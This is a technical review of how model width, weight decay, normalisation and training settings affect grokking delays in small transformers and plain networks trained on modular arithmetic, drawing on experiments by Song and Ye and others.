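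The value of 0.785 affects only the width at which capacity matches the data. At 2.16 bits per parameter, that width would fall to about 18. The crossing would not move, because every f would shrink by the same factor and the fitted γ would grow to compensate.

Song and Ye fitted the formulas to models with f between 0.22 and 2.75, so the last three rows are extrapolations. The first row is effectively an extrapolation too, because their runs stopped at 5,000 epochs.

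### Why the curves stop crossing at larger primes

When a model gains 1% more parameters, its generalisation time falls by about b per cent, or 1.1%. Its memorisation time falls by about γf per cent, which is 7.7% at f = 0.5 but only 0.3% at f = 0.02. Memorising therefore catches up with generalising only while γf is larger than b, that is, while

f > b/γ ≈ 0.072

The ratio T_mem / T_gen is lowest at f ≈ 0.072. If memorising is still slower than generalising there, it is slower at every size and the curves never cross.

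At that value of f, the memorisation time is B · exp(b) epochs for every prime. But the model that has this capacity fraction gets larger as p increases, because P has to grow in proportion to K, or roughly as p^2.21. Putting this into the formula for generalisation time gives

T_gen ∝ p^(−0.45) · p^(−1.109 × 2.21) ≈ p^(−2.9)

At the model size most favourable to memorising, generalising gets faster as p increases, while the speed of memorising stays the same. At p = 97, memorising takes about a fifth as long as generalising at this size. This ratio grows as p^2.9 and reaches 1 at p ≈ 168, about 1.73 times 97. Song and Ye give a more exact value of 167.9, with the last crossing at about 1.8 million parameters. The first prime without a crossing is 173.

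This value applies to training on half of the table. With a smaller share, K is lower and models take longer to generalise, and both changes should raise the critical prime.

The critical prime is much less certain than the crossing at p = 97. When Song and Ye refitted the formulas to resampled sets of their ten primes, 95% of the estimates of the critical prime fell between 149 and 193. The capacity fraction of 0.072 is also far below the range they used for fitting. They later measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, and the average curves still crossed at all six. The formulas are therefore wrong about where the crossings end, at least for 173 and the next few primes.

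For primes below 168, the formulas also give a second crossing at a larger size, because the ratio rises again once f is below 0.072. For p = 97, this crossing would be at about 5.7 million parameters, and larger models should again generalise without a delay. Song and Ye do not consider this second crossing established.

### Generalising sooner, but with a delay

On this view, a larger model can generalise sooner than a smaller one and still be the only one of the two that groks. Suppose p = 97 and a model of width 48 generalises after 400 epochs. Memorising would take it about 4,900 epochs, so it learns the rule first and has no delay. By the same formulas, a model of width 96 memorises after about 23 epochs and generalises after about 92. Its delay is about 69 epochs, but it generalises more than 300 epochs before the narrower model.

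A longer delay may therefore mean only that a model fitted the training set earlier, not that it learned the rule more slowly. Studies that report only the delay, or only whether a model grokked, cannot distinguish these two cases.

### How well the two times represent the race

The exponential formula for memorisation time is a curve fitted to data, and it fails when models are close to full. Song and Ye had to leave out 966 memorisation runs that did not finish in time, and the fit rests on the 674 that did. Leaving out the slowest runs makes the averages too low. They also ran a few models at p = 113, two seeds each, some of them for up to 30,000 epochs. The table compares these with a second version of the fit, T_mem ≈ 12.07 · exp(11.11f), which uses all the widths they measured:

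| Width | f | Epochs from the formula | Epochs measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 0.04 | 18 | 17 |
| 64 | 0.38 | 800 | 814 |
| 56 | 0.49 | 2,700 | 10,416 and 11,724 |
| 52 | 0.56 | 6,000 | More than 30,000 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 9,600 | More than 30,000 |

The formula works well up to f ≈ 0.4 and then underestimates memorisation time by a factor of four or more. If anything, this helps the main argument, because models just above the capacity threshold are even slower to memorise than the formula predicts. The constants depend on the training procedure. In a separate analysis, γ fell from 17.6 to 7.2 when the researchers used the whole training set in every step instead of batches of 512.

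Song and Ye offer a tentative reason for the exponential. Suppose that each stored example blocks c of the P directions in which the weights can move, because moving in them would spoil its answer. If the blocked directions are random, the expected share of an update's squared length that survives n examples is

(1 − c/P)^n ≈ exp(−nc/P)

and the time needed to fit the last few examples grows as exp(nc/P). Setting c to V − 1 gives values of γ between 11.6 at p = 97 and 15.4 at p = 139, close to the fitted ones. They made this comparison after seeing the data, however, and nobody has measured c. The argument also implies that γ should rise by a third between these primes, while the fit uses a single value for all of them.

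The generalisation time has a different problem, because it is not measured separately from memorising. It comes from ordinary runs on the real task, in which the network may memorise first and then have to leave the memorised solution. It also comes from the same test accuracy curve as the delay, with a threshold of 99% instead of 98%, so a run with a long delay has a late T_gen almost by definition. The memorisation time is the only independent part of the prediction, and the experiments in effect test whether the time to fit random labels can stand in for the time to fit the real training set.

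Two papers give reasons to doubt that it can. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that networks don't fit real data by brute-force memorising. Some real examples were consistently easy to learn, while random examples differed much less in difficulty. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits, 20,000 of which had random labels. The network fitted the correctly labelled images much faster than the randomly labelled ones. Test accuracy peaked at around epoch 20, when the network had fitted the correct labels but had barely started on the random ones.

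A division table has few of the partial regularities that help a network fit images. One of them, that 0 divided by anything is 0, covers only about 1% of the table. But a network that has partly learned the division rule can already use it on some of the training pairs, which should help it reach 99% training accuracy sooner than it would on random labels. Memorisation times measured on random labels would then be too long, and the predicted crossing would come at too large a model. Song and Ye found an error in this direction, with grokking typically starting at about a third fewer parameters than the crossing of the measured curves.

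*Memorization in image classification* (2026) notes that even when labels are random, regularities in the inputs can still influence how a network learns them. Song and Ye avoided this by also drawing the inputs at random, including the positions that normally hold the division and equals signs. This tests memorising more purely but is less like the real task. Huang and colleagues stayed closer to the real task by keeping the real pairs and randomising only the labels. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same models.

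Song and Ye measure training accuracy with dropout on and test accuracy with dropout off, which lengthens T_mem but not T_gen. This makes T_mem two to fourteen times longer, with the largest effect in narrow models, so measuring both accuracies the same way would move the crossing to smaller models. At p = 97 and width 48, the formulas give a memorising time 12 times the generalisation time, so a correction of more than 12 times, which is within that range, would reverse the order.

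## The view that architecture matters by changing how training proceeds

Width, depth and other design choices change the size of a network's starting weights, how far each update moves them and which features the network learns first. Some researchers think that these changes determine when the network generalises, and that weight decay λ and parameter count P don't decide this directly. On this view, two models with the same λ and P can behave very differently.

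Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, found a large difference of this kind. They trained one-layer transformers of width 128 on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with weight decay λ = 1 and learning rate η = 0.0006. Only two of ten runs of the unmodified model generalised within 50,000 epochs, after 44,100 epochs on average. In another version, they rescaled each token's vector at every stage of the network, and each row of the output matrix, to length one. All ten runs of that version generalised, after 660 epochs on average. The rescaling adds no parameters, but it changes the size of the network's outputs, so either the fixed length or the output size could explain the difference.

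### What a fixed λ leaves free

With AdamW, fixing the learning rate η and weight decay λ fixes the fraction by which the weights shrink at each step. It doesn't fix how large that shrinkage is relative to the gradient step, or how much it changes the network's outputs.

Consider a d × d weight matrix. By default, PyTorch draws each entry of such a matrix uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, which gives a mean square of 1/(3d). With d² entries, the norm is about

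√(d² · 1/(3d)) = √(d/3)

On the first step, Adam's ratio m̂/√v̂ is either 1 or −1 for every weight with a non-zero gradient, so the gradient moves each weight by η. Over the whole matrix, that step has a norm of ηd. For η = 0.001 and λ = 1:

| | Width 128 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting norm, √(d/3) | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| Norm of the first gradient step, ηd | 0.128 | 0.512 |
| Gradient step as a share of the norm | 2.0% | 3.9% |
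| Decay step as a share of the norm | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The gradient step is 20 times as large as the decay step at width 128 and 39 times as large at width 512. By this measure, the same λ regularises the wider matrix about half as strongly, at least at the start of training.

Depth, by contrast, affects how quickly weight decay shrinks the network's output. In a plain ReLU network with k weight matrices and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^k. After 1,000 steps of decay alone at ηλ = 0.001, the weights are at 37% of their original size. The output falls to 14% of its original size with two matrices and to 0.03% with eight. In a deeper network, the gradient must therefore counteract more shrinkage to keep the outputs the same size.

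Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found statistical signs that width interacts with learning rate and weight decay. He trained plain networks with two hidden layers at widths of 128, 256 and 512, and fitted a formula for the logarithm of the time to generalise. The interactions of width with learning rate (+0.35) and with weight decay (−0.23) were both significant. Because the formula predicts time, a positive coefficient means slower generalisation. The coefficients therefore imply that wider networks gain less from a higher learning rate and more from stronger decay, which would fit the table above, where decay is relatively weak in the wider matrix. Kataria concludes the opposite, that wider networks gain more from a higher learning rate and are less sensitive to decay.

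### Starting norms and target norms

Quadrupling the width from 128 to 512 doubles the starting norm. If the norm at which the network generalises stayed the same, the delay law would add only

ln 2 / (ηλ) ≈ 693 steps

at ηλ = 0.001, or about 2,900 steps with the slower shrinkage measured for AdamW (κ ≈ 0.24). This assumes that the norm after memorising doubles too.

The target norm may also change with width. If it grew as √d, like the starting norm, the delay would stay the same. If the network instead generalised at a fixed root-mean-square weight, the target norm would grow roughly in proportion to d, and the wider model would generalise 693 steps sooner.

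The available measurements don't settle which of these is right. Manir and Rupa measured a root-mean-square weight about three times as high at width 256 as at width 512, but the wider networks have many more weights. Multiplying by the square root of the parameter count gives a total norm of about 30 for the plain network of width 256 and 24 or 25 for two plain networks of width 512 with the same activation function. The total norm changed little, although the starting norm rose from about 158 to 224. But the networks also differed in depth, learning rate and weight decay, and each was run only once. Their two transformers of width 512 generalised at total norms of about 46 with λ = 1 and 29 with λ = 5, so width alone can't determine the target norm.

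Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, also found that the target depends on weight decay. In a plain network trained on addition modulo 59, the target fell from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3. It rose with the modulus p, roughly as p^0.38. They did not vary the width.

The same experiments suggest that the starting norm matters little under AdamW with strong decay. When the researchers started the network with smaller weights, the norm drifted back to its usual path and the network generalised at about the usual time. Rescaling the weights once after memorisation, to between 70% and 130% of the target norm, changed the median time to generalise by a factor of only 1.2. In Kataria's runs, the norm at memorisation did not predict the time to generalise (rank correlation 0.06 across 14 runs), but how fast the norm fell did.

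### Normalisation and the effective learning rate

Many transformers contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector, divides the result by its standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. If all the weights that produce the vector double, the division cancels the change, so shrinking those weights doesn't make the network's function any simpler.

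Weight decay still matters in such a network because an update of a given length turns a short weight vector further than a long one. To account for this, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, define an effective learning rate of η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for Adam, where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the weight norm. With Adam, halving the norm has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites two earlier studies in which weight decay helped mainly by raising this effective rate.

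The effective rate eventually settles. Since changing the length of the weight vector doesn't change the output, the gradient is at right angles to the vector. An update of length u then raises the squared norm by u², while decay lowers it by about 2ηλ‖θ‖². When the two balance,

u / ‖θ‖ = √(2ηλ)

which is the effective rate that *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) gives for stochastic gradient descent. At ηλ = 0.001, each update is about 4.5% as long as the weight vector. Width does not appear in the formula. In a normalised network that has reached this balance, equal ηλ should therefore mean equal relative steps at any width. Reaching the balance takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, though, and many networks have memorised the training set by then.

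Lyle and colleagues tested how much the effective learning rate matters for grokking. They trained a transformer with one attention block on 20% of the addition table modulo 117, over a range of learning rates and weight decay strengths. They let the weight norm change freely in one set of runs, and periodically rescaled the weights to keep it roughly constant in the other. Without layer normalisation, the rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently, while the others needed strong weight decay to do so. The norm therefore did not have to fall for the networks to generalise, provided the updates were large enough relative to the weights.

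When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, the rescaled networks failed to generalise at all, so a high effective learning rate is not sufficient for generalisation. They argue that normalisation made the attention inputs much larger, so each token attended to too few others, and that the network could not correct this because its norm was fixed. Applying weight decay to the learned scales in the normalisation layers restored generalisation.

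### Lazy and rich training

The size of the updates also affects what the network learns. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the output is almost a linear function of them:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the starting weights and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In lazy training, the gradients at w₀ act as fixed features, and training only learns how to combine them. In rich training, the features themselves change.

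In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed that a network groks when it first fits the training set lazily, with features poorly suited to the task, and learns better features later. They observed grokking in a plain network with 100 hidden units that learned addition modulo 23 without weight decay, while the norm of its weights rose.

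Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, explained why lazy training does so badly on this task. A lazy network treats the p numbers as interchangeable symbols, so addition is as hard for it to learn as any relabelled version of the addition table. They proved that a lazy network needs at least a constant fraction of all the examples to generalise, however large p is. A network that has left the lazy regime and keeps its largest weights small can generalise from a fraction that shrinks as p grows. In their experiments on plain networks, the features barely changed until the network had fitted the training set, and then changed a great deal. With small enough starting weights, the delay before generalisation disappeared.

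Kumar and colleagues list greater width, larger starting weights and a larger output scale among the changes that make training lazier. This suggests that wider networks take longer to generalise after memorising. But the theory behind the effect of width covers gradient descent. With AdamW at a fixed learning rate, the first steps are larger relative to the weights in a wider matrix, which should make training less lazy. The theory therefore gives no clear prediction of how width affects the transformers in most grokking experiments.

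Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that the change from lazy to rich training can be sudden. They considered networks in which scaling all the weights by c scales the output by a power of c, as in the ReLU example above. If the starting weights are α times their usual size, α is large and the decay is small, the change comes after about

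ln α / (ηλ)

steps. Until then, the weights shrink but hardly change direction. This formula has the same form as the delay law, and decay has a similar role in it, because it ends the lazy phase. The norm alone can't explain generalisation in these networks, since any classifier they can represent at one norm they can also represent at every other.

The starting weights matter more here than in the AdamW experiments because the decay is so slow. In one example, with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, the time constant 1/(ηλ) is five million steps. The network fitted its training set within a million steps and generalised after about ten million.

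Lyu and colleagues also constructed a task on which the lazy solution generalises but the solution reached later in training does not. The network reached perfect test accuracy, then suddenly lost much of it. Weight decay can therefore move a network away from a good solution if the kind of solution it favours doesn't suit the task.

### Moving layer normalisation within a transformer

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, changed where a one-layer transformer applies layer normalisation. The model had width 128 and four heads. They trained it on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 for 10,000 epochs, with learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1. The parameter count P barely changed, because one normalisation layer adds only 256 parameters to more than 200,000.

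Attention uses each token's vector in three ways. Queries and keys determine how much one token draws on another, and values supply the information it draws. The position of the normalisation had a large effect:

| Inputs normalised | Result |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward part | Fastest generalisation |
| Feed-forward part and all of attention | Second fastest of the four main versions |
| All of attention | Slightly faster than no normalisation |
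| None | Slowest of the four main versions |
| Values only | Much faster than no normalisation, but slower than normalising the feed-forward part |
| Queries and keys only | No generalisation within 10,000 epochs |

How fast a version fitted the training set did not predict how soon it generalised. All four main versions learned periodic features like those Nanda and colleagues found. The versions generalised in a similar order in three-layer models of width 64.

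Singh and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. During memorisation, the network without normalisation relied on the lengths of the vectors entering the feed-forward part. Removing the lengths raised the training loss sharply, but the effect weakened as the network generalised. Normalising the inputs to the feed-forward part removes that shortcut from the start. Normalising only queries and keys made attention more concentrated, which is a problem because the network has to combine information from a and b.

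They also questioned the evidence for lazy training in transformers. Kumar and colleagues had multiplied the output of a one-layer transformer by a factor α and found that the delay vanished at α = 0.15. Their method divides the learning rate by α² to keep the updates comparable. This works for plain gradient descent on squared error, where the gradient grows as α². With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient grows roughly as α, and Adam's rescaling cancels that factor, so dividing the learning rate by α² makes the updates unequal.

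At α = 0.15, the rule multiplies the learning rate by 44, which increases the shrinkage per step by the same factor. Under the delay law, the faster shrinkage alone would make the delay 44 times shorter. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.001, the trend reversed, and models with a larger α generalised sooner.

Singh and colleagues also found that the features just before the output changed continuously during training, well before the network generalised. They conclude that the transformer learns features throughout and is never really lazy. This is suggestive, but they did not compare the network with its linear approximation, so they can't tell how much the early changes contributed to fitting the training set. Mohamadi and colleagues did measure an early lazy phase, but in plain networks trained with gradient descent, so both results could be right for their own set-ups.

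### Whether architecture only changes how fast decay works

Defenders of the weight-decay view can accept much of this and argue that normalisation, activation functions and width change how quickly decay takes effect, while the fall in weight norm still controls when the network generalises. Kataria's finding that the speed of this fall predicts the time to generalise supports their view.

Truong, Doan and colleagues tested the role of the norm directly. Their plain network generalised at a norm of about 54.6 when they let it train freely with λ = 1. In other runs, they held the norm at a chosen value from a point after memorisation onwards. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise:

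| Norm held at | η = 0.001 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network could generalise at every norm tested, so 54.6 is not a threshold. But raising the norm by 53% made generalisation take 19 times as long at η = 0.001, while raising the learning rate eightfold made it only 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast. If only the effective learning rate η/‖θ‖ mattered, raising the norm by 53% would have the same effect as cutting η by about a third. In this network, which has no normalisation, the norm must also affect training in some other way, probably through the size of the outputs.

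This may also explain why experiments that fix the norm seem to disagree. Lyle and colleagues held it near its starting value, and their networks generalised quickly. In the earlier runs, the norm was fixed at the point of memorisation, when it was probably near its peak, and the networks did not generalise. Because the relationship is so steep, a long delay at a high norm would look like a permanent failure.

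The strength of the effect depends on the architecture, however. In a one-layer attention model without normalisation, the time to generalise rose about 100-fold as the held norm went from 85% to 115% of its usual value, compared with ninefold in the plain network. With layer normalisation, where rescaling the weights leaves most of the function unchanged, holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value at most about doubled the time to generalise.

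Some networks also generalise without weight decay, so their architecture cannot be helping by speeding up the decay. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), a transformer with fixed-length token vectors and a normalised output matrix reached 100% test accuracy after 2,480 epochs on average with λ = 0. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay on addition and subtraction while the norm kept rising. Defenders of the weight-decay view would have to attribute these cases to the regularising effect of gradient descent that Varma and colleagues suggested.

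### A test that would separate the two explanations

An experimenter could vary width while controlling the weight norm. They would first train networks without normalisation at several widths, on the same training examples, and record the norm at which each width normally generalises. They would then switch off weight decay and rescale the weights after every step, so that each network's norm follows the same path relative to the value recorded for its width.

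If width affects the delay only by changing how fast decay shrinks the weights, the differences in delay should disappear when the norm is held fixed. If they remain, width must also act in another way. Repeating the runs with learning rates that give every network the same relative step size would show whether update size is responsible. Truong, Doan and colleagues already have a method for holding the norm fixed, but have used it at only one width per architecture.

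## What happens as the model gets wider

Song and Ye ran the most detailed test of width at a fixed weight decay. They trained two-layer, one-head transformers at λ = 1 on division modulo each of the ten primes from 97 to 139. The widths were every even number from 20 to 128 and every multiple of ten from 130 to 1,000. They ran each combination of width and prime with ten random seeds for up to 5,000 epochs. At p = 97, the narrowest model has 16,860 parameters and the widest has about 32 million.

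The narrowest models often fail to learn even the training set, somewhat wider ones generalise immediately, and the widest grok.

For several primes, the narrowest models that succeed have slightly fewer parameters than they would need to store the training answers as a list, so they must have found a more compact solution.

Song and Ye define the onset of grokking as the smallest model for which all ten runs have a positive delay. At p = 97, the onset is at width 54 or below. The shortest delay at width 54 was two epochs.

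### The predicted and observed onset

If model size determines the outcome by changing how fast the model memorises and generalises, grokking should begin at the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising. Song and Ye measured both times for the ten primes and compared the size where the times were equal with the size where grokking began. The rank correlation was 0.988, so ordering the primes by either size gives almost the same result.

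A high rank correlation is easy to get here because larger primes mean more answers to memorise, so both sizes grow with p. Anything else that grows with p would also rank the primes almost correctly. Song and Ye's regressions are more informative. Adding the crossing to a regression on p alone, or on the size at which capacity matches the data, clearly improved the fit. Adding p to a regression on the crossing made no detectable difference. The crossing therefore seems to contain information that p and capacity do not, although ten data points are too few to be sure.

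The onset also came earlier than predicted, at a median of 32% fewer parameters than the crossing. At p = 97, that difference would put the onset at a width of about 53 instead of 64 or 65.

In a second study, Song and Ye measured both times at eleven larger primes, from 149 to 197, with five seeds per width. The order of the two average times correctly indicated whether all five runs would have a delay in 77 of 106 cases. It was right in all nine cases at p = 149 but in only five of ten at each of p = 173 and p = 181. This is probably because the two times are close over a wide range of widths at the larger primes, so small errors can reverse their order.

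### Larger primes and smaller training sets

The fitted formulas imply that no width should consistently grok beyond p ≈ 168. Song and Ye ran ten seeds per width and still found consistent grokking at three widths for p = 173, one for p = 181 and one for p = 191. At p = 193, 197 and 199, none of the widths they tried had a delay in every run, so the trend matches the prediction but the boundary is approximate.

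The result at p = 197 was hard to predict from the smaller primes. Extending the trend of the ten observed onsets puts the next one at about 810,000 parameters, or a width of about 153, but Song and Ye tested widths on both sides of that width and found no onset.

A model with "no consistent grokking" can still have a delay in some runs. For example, at p = 197 and width 316, eight of ten runs had a delay of one or two epochs and the other two had none. At p = 149 and width 1,000, the average delay over five runs was 36 epochs, but at least one run had no delay.

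Reducing the training share brings consistent grokking back at p = 197, as the formulas predict. The table gives the smallest model for which all five runs had a delay:

| Share of the table used for training | Width at onset | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 316 | 3.3 million |
| 40% | 148 | 760,000 |
| 30% | 76 | 215,000 |
| 25% | 52 | 107,000 |

Width 316 qualifies in the first row with the five seeds used in the table, but not with ten. Even so, halving the training share reduced the model size at which grokking began by a factor of about 31 at the same weight decay, so there is no single width at which transformers start to grok at λ = 1.

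### How long the delays are

Near the onset, the delays are so short that "grokking" may be a misleading term. At p = 127, the shortest delays were one epoch at width 78, four at width 80 and two at width 82. At p = 139, they were one or two epochs around width 96 and between 8 and 16 around width 224.

At p = 97, an epoch has ten steps, so the two-epoch delay at width 54 lasted about 20 steps. With ηλ = 0.001, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by 2% in that time, which seems too little to move a network from a memorised solution to a general one. More likely, the network was already learning the rule when it finished fitting the training set, and its training accuracy passed the threshold slightly before its test accuracy did.

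Wider models have longer delays. In one run at p = 113 and width 128, Song and Ye measured training and test accuracy with dropout off. Training accuracy reached 99% by epoch 55 and test accuracy by epoch 95, a delay of about 520 steps. Weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 40% over that period, so it could plausibly have contributed to the rise in test accuracy.

Even in that run, the network had begun learning the rule before it fitted the training set. Song and Ye tracked the periodic patterns in its weights that the finished solution relied on most. By epoch 40, these patterns were already more than twice as strong as the average across all patterns. This is only one run, and they chose the patterns after training, but it suggests that learning the rule overlaps with fitting the training set.

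A delay of 520 steps is fairly typical for a transformer with this much decay. With the same λ and η, Truong and colleagues measured delays for addition that fell from 2,086 steps at p = 53 to 585 steps at p = 127.

The delay in Power and colleagues' million-step division run was far longer than those in Song and Ye's sweep. Power and colleagues' usual model had two layers, a width of 128 and four heads, similar in shape to Song and Ye's wider models. The most obvious reason for the difference is that the division run used no weight decay. Song and Ye's sweep shows that extra width can introduce a delay, but not that it can produce one that long at λ = 1.

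### How seeds and thresholds move the onset

Requiring a delay in every run makes the onset depend on the number of runs. If 90% of runs at some width have a delay, the chance that five runs all have one is 0.9⁵, or 59%, while the chance that ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Running more seeds can therefore change a model's classification from "grokking" to "non-grokking" even if its behavior stays the same.

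In Song and Ye's data, the number of seeds affected how some combinations of width and prime were classified. When they added seeds to 269 combinations that initially had fewer than ten, bringing each up to ten, 12 stopped counting as consistent grokking. Across their full map, which includes the larger primes, using only five seeds everywhere would change 76 of 1,736 classifications.

The rule also leaves out many delays. The map contains 17,360 runs, and 634 of its combinations do not count as consistent grokking, but about 38% of the runs in those combinations had a positive delay.

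An average or median delay would depend less on the number of seeds. Song and Ye tried both but could not locate the onset for any prime because some runs of the narrower models did not finish within the training budget.

The accuracy thresholds matter too. Song and Ye chose 98% for test accuracy because some runs stayed just above that level for many epochs before matching their training accuracy, and they did not want to count those as grokking. They repeated the analysis with the same threshold for training and test accuracy:

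| Training threshold | Test threshold | Median onset, relative to the crossing | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 32% fewer parameters | 0.988 |
| 95% | 95% | 37% fewer | 0.988 |
| 98% | 98% | 44% fewer | 0.988 |
| 99% | 99% | 51% fewer (nine primes) | 0.967 |

The order of the primes hardly changes, but the predicted size can be about 1.5 to 2 times the observed size.

Width affects the grokking delay in a way that weight decay alone cannot explain. With λ, η and the training data unchanged, a wider transformer can have a delay where a narrower one has none. But the change is gradual, and the width at which it happens depends on the share of data used for training, the thresholds and the number of seeds.

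### Rounding errors can change the outcome of a run

Two runs with the same width, data and seed can still end differently. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, studied this in a two-layer transformer with a width of 16 and 11,856 parameters, trained on arithmetic with moduli of at most 10. Ootani counted a run as grokked if its best test accuracy reached 70%, whether or not there was a delay, and reported the share of seeds that succeeded.

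Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Changing the number of processor threads from one to four changes this order and nothing else. For (a + b) mod 10, this changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. One seed's best test accuracy fell from 80% to zero, while another's rose from 25% to 100%.

The overall success rate barely changed, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the success totals were 86 and 85. The rounding errors affected which seeds succeeded but had no detectable effect on how many did.

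Song and Ye found less sensitivity when they repeated some of their runs on a second type of GPU. The presence or absence of a delay was unchanged in 234 of 235 runs in one comparison and in 192 of 200 in a later one. Still, one model near the onset, with width 74 at p = 127, went from a shortest delay of one epoch to no delay.

A single run at each of two widths is therefore weak evidence about the effect of width, at least where some seeds succeed and others fail. Even with ten seeds per setting, Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points as noise.

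### Whether wider models generalise at all

In Song and Ye's full map, 98% of runs reached a test accuracy of 98%. Nearly all the others reached neither the training nor the test threshold, and one run fitted the training set without generalising in time. Only one combination, width 20 at p = 149, had no successful run. Even very wide two-layer transformers therefore almost always generalised at λ = 1 with half of the table used for training. Verma's 85-million-parameter model collapsed at the same λ, but it was also much deeper and had more heads.

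Width matters more when data is scarce. In the 2024 experiments by Huang and colleagues, 3,000 training pairs, about 23% of the addition table, were enough for models of width 64 but not for models of width 32. They tested 15 widths from 4 to 100, with 11 seeds each, and found that test accuracy did not improve steadily with width. With 3,000 pairs, average accuracy dipped between widths 28 and 36 before rising again. This dip was milder than the one with 2,600 pairs, where accuracy dropped to zero.

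At width 8, where the model is too narrow to memorise all 3,000 pairs, some runs generalised much more slowly than others with the same settings, or not at all. The weight norm rose when these narrow models generalised, but fell when models of width 64 did. The cause of a late rise in test accuracy may therefore differ between the two widths. The narrow model still has training errors that it can only reduce by learning the rule, while the wide one has already fitted all its training data.

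Extra material to memorise can also prevent generalisation. Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with at least as many subtraction examples with random answers. Test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the model was about 1,570 times as large as one that could learn addition alone. They increased depth along with width, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of width.

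A shortage of training data can be mistaken for a shortage of parameters. Ootani's small transformer learned the task (a·b + c·d) mod 10 in none of ten runs when trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, in four of ten with 20%, and in all ten with 30%.

Weight decay had just as large an effect. On (a + b) mod 10, the success rate was 20% without decay, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at λ = 0.1 and 0% at λ = 1. Song and Ye's models did well at λ = 1, but this does not prove that narrow models tolerate less decay, because Ootani's learning rate was three times as high, which triples the shrinkage per step, and the task and batch size also differed.

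Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google had described a similar pattern earlier, in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (2023). They trained over a thousand small plain networks, nine for each combination of settings. The task was to determine whether the first three digits of a 30-digit sequence of ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. The other 27 digits did not affect the answer but could help a network memorise.

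As Pearce and colleagues increased weight decay, their networks went from only memorising, to grokking, to generalising immediately, and finally to learning nothing. They concluded that grokking happens only when the model size, weight decay and amount of data are all suitable. On this account, the same weight decay can be too weak for one model and too strong for another.

They also found that a network with just five hidden units learned addition modulo 67 perfectly when they placed the input numbers around a circle in advance. Their ordinary network for the same task, which had to learn its own representation, had 24 hidden units and 3,216 weights. A narrow model may therefore fail because training does not find the rule, even though the model is wide enough to represent it.

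Very simple networks seem to generalise at many widths. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) examines networks whose hidden units square their input, using the idea of *basin selection*, in which training ends up in one of several regions of good solutions. Networks of every tested width eventually learned modular arithmetic. The wider ones ended with a higher local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how many independent directions in the weights affect the solution, so a wide network does not just learn a narrow network's solution and leave its remaining units unused.

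Manir and Rupa's plain networks are less useful for this question. With the GELU activation function, all five runs grokked at width 512 and none did at width 256, but the narrower networks had four times as much weight decay. Some of the width-512 networks also failed to grok at that stronger decay, so width may have had no effect.

These experiments suggest that extra width mainly helps models generalise when they are very narrow or have few training examples. Between those cases, there can be a range of widths where adding width hurts. Once a two-layer transformer is reasonably wide and trains on half of the table, making it wider rarely changes whether it generalises at λ = 1.

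### How quickly wider models generalise

At p = 97, doubling the width from 64 to 128 multiplies the number of parameters by 3.8, which according to Song and Ye's formula should make generalisation about 4.4 times as fast. But they fitted the formula to fairly narrow models. At p = 113, for example, the fit includes no width above about 84.

For wider models, the gain nearly disappears. Song and Ye followed one run at each of four widths (64, 128, 256 and 512) at p = 113. The overall trend was a fall of only about a fifth in generalisation time as the width rose eightfold, though the times did not fall at every step. Extending the formula over the same range would predict a fall of about 90-fold. At very large widths, the models became slower again both to fit the training set and to generalise.

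Plain networks also show a small effect. Of Kataria's 384 configurations, 297 passed 95% test accuracy. Without the interactions between settings, his formula for the number of steps T they needed is:

T ∝ width^(−0.27) × share^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

Doubling the width makes generalisation about 1.2 times as fast, compared with about 4.1 times for doubling the training share and about 1.6 times for doubling weight decay. The width exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the speedup from doubling the width could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to almost 40%. The estimate also rests on only three widths, with one seed for each configuration.

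Song and Ye's own experiments with a simple two-layer network gave a similar result. Between 128 and 2,048 hidden units, each doubling of the width changed the time to generalise by only 5–7%. The most likely explanation for the different results is that extra width speeds up generalisation a great deal in narrow models and much less in wide ones.

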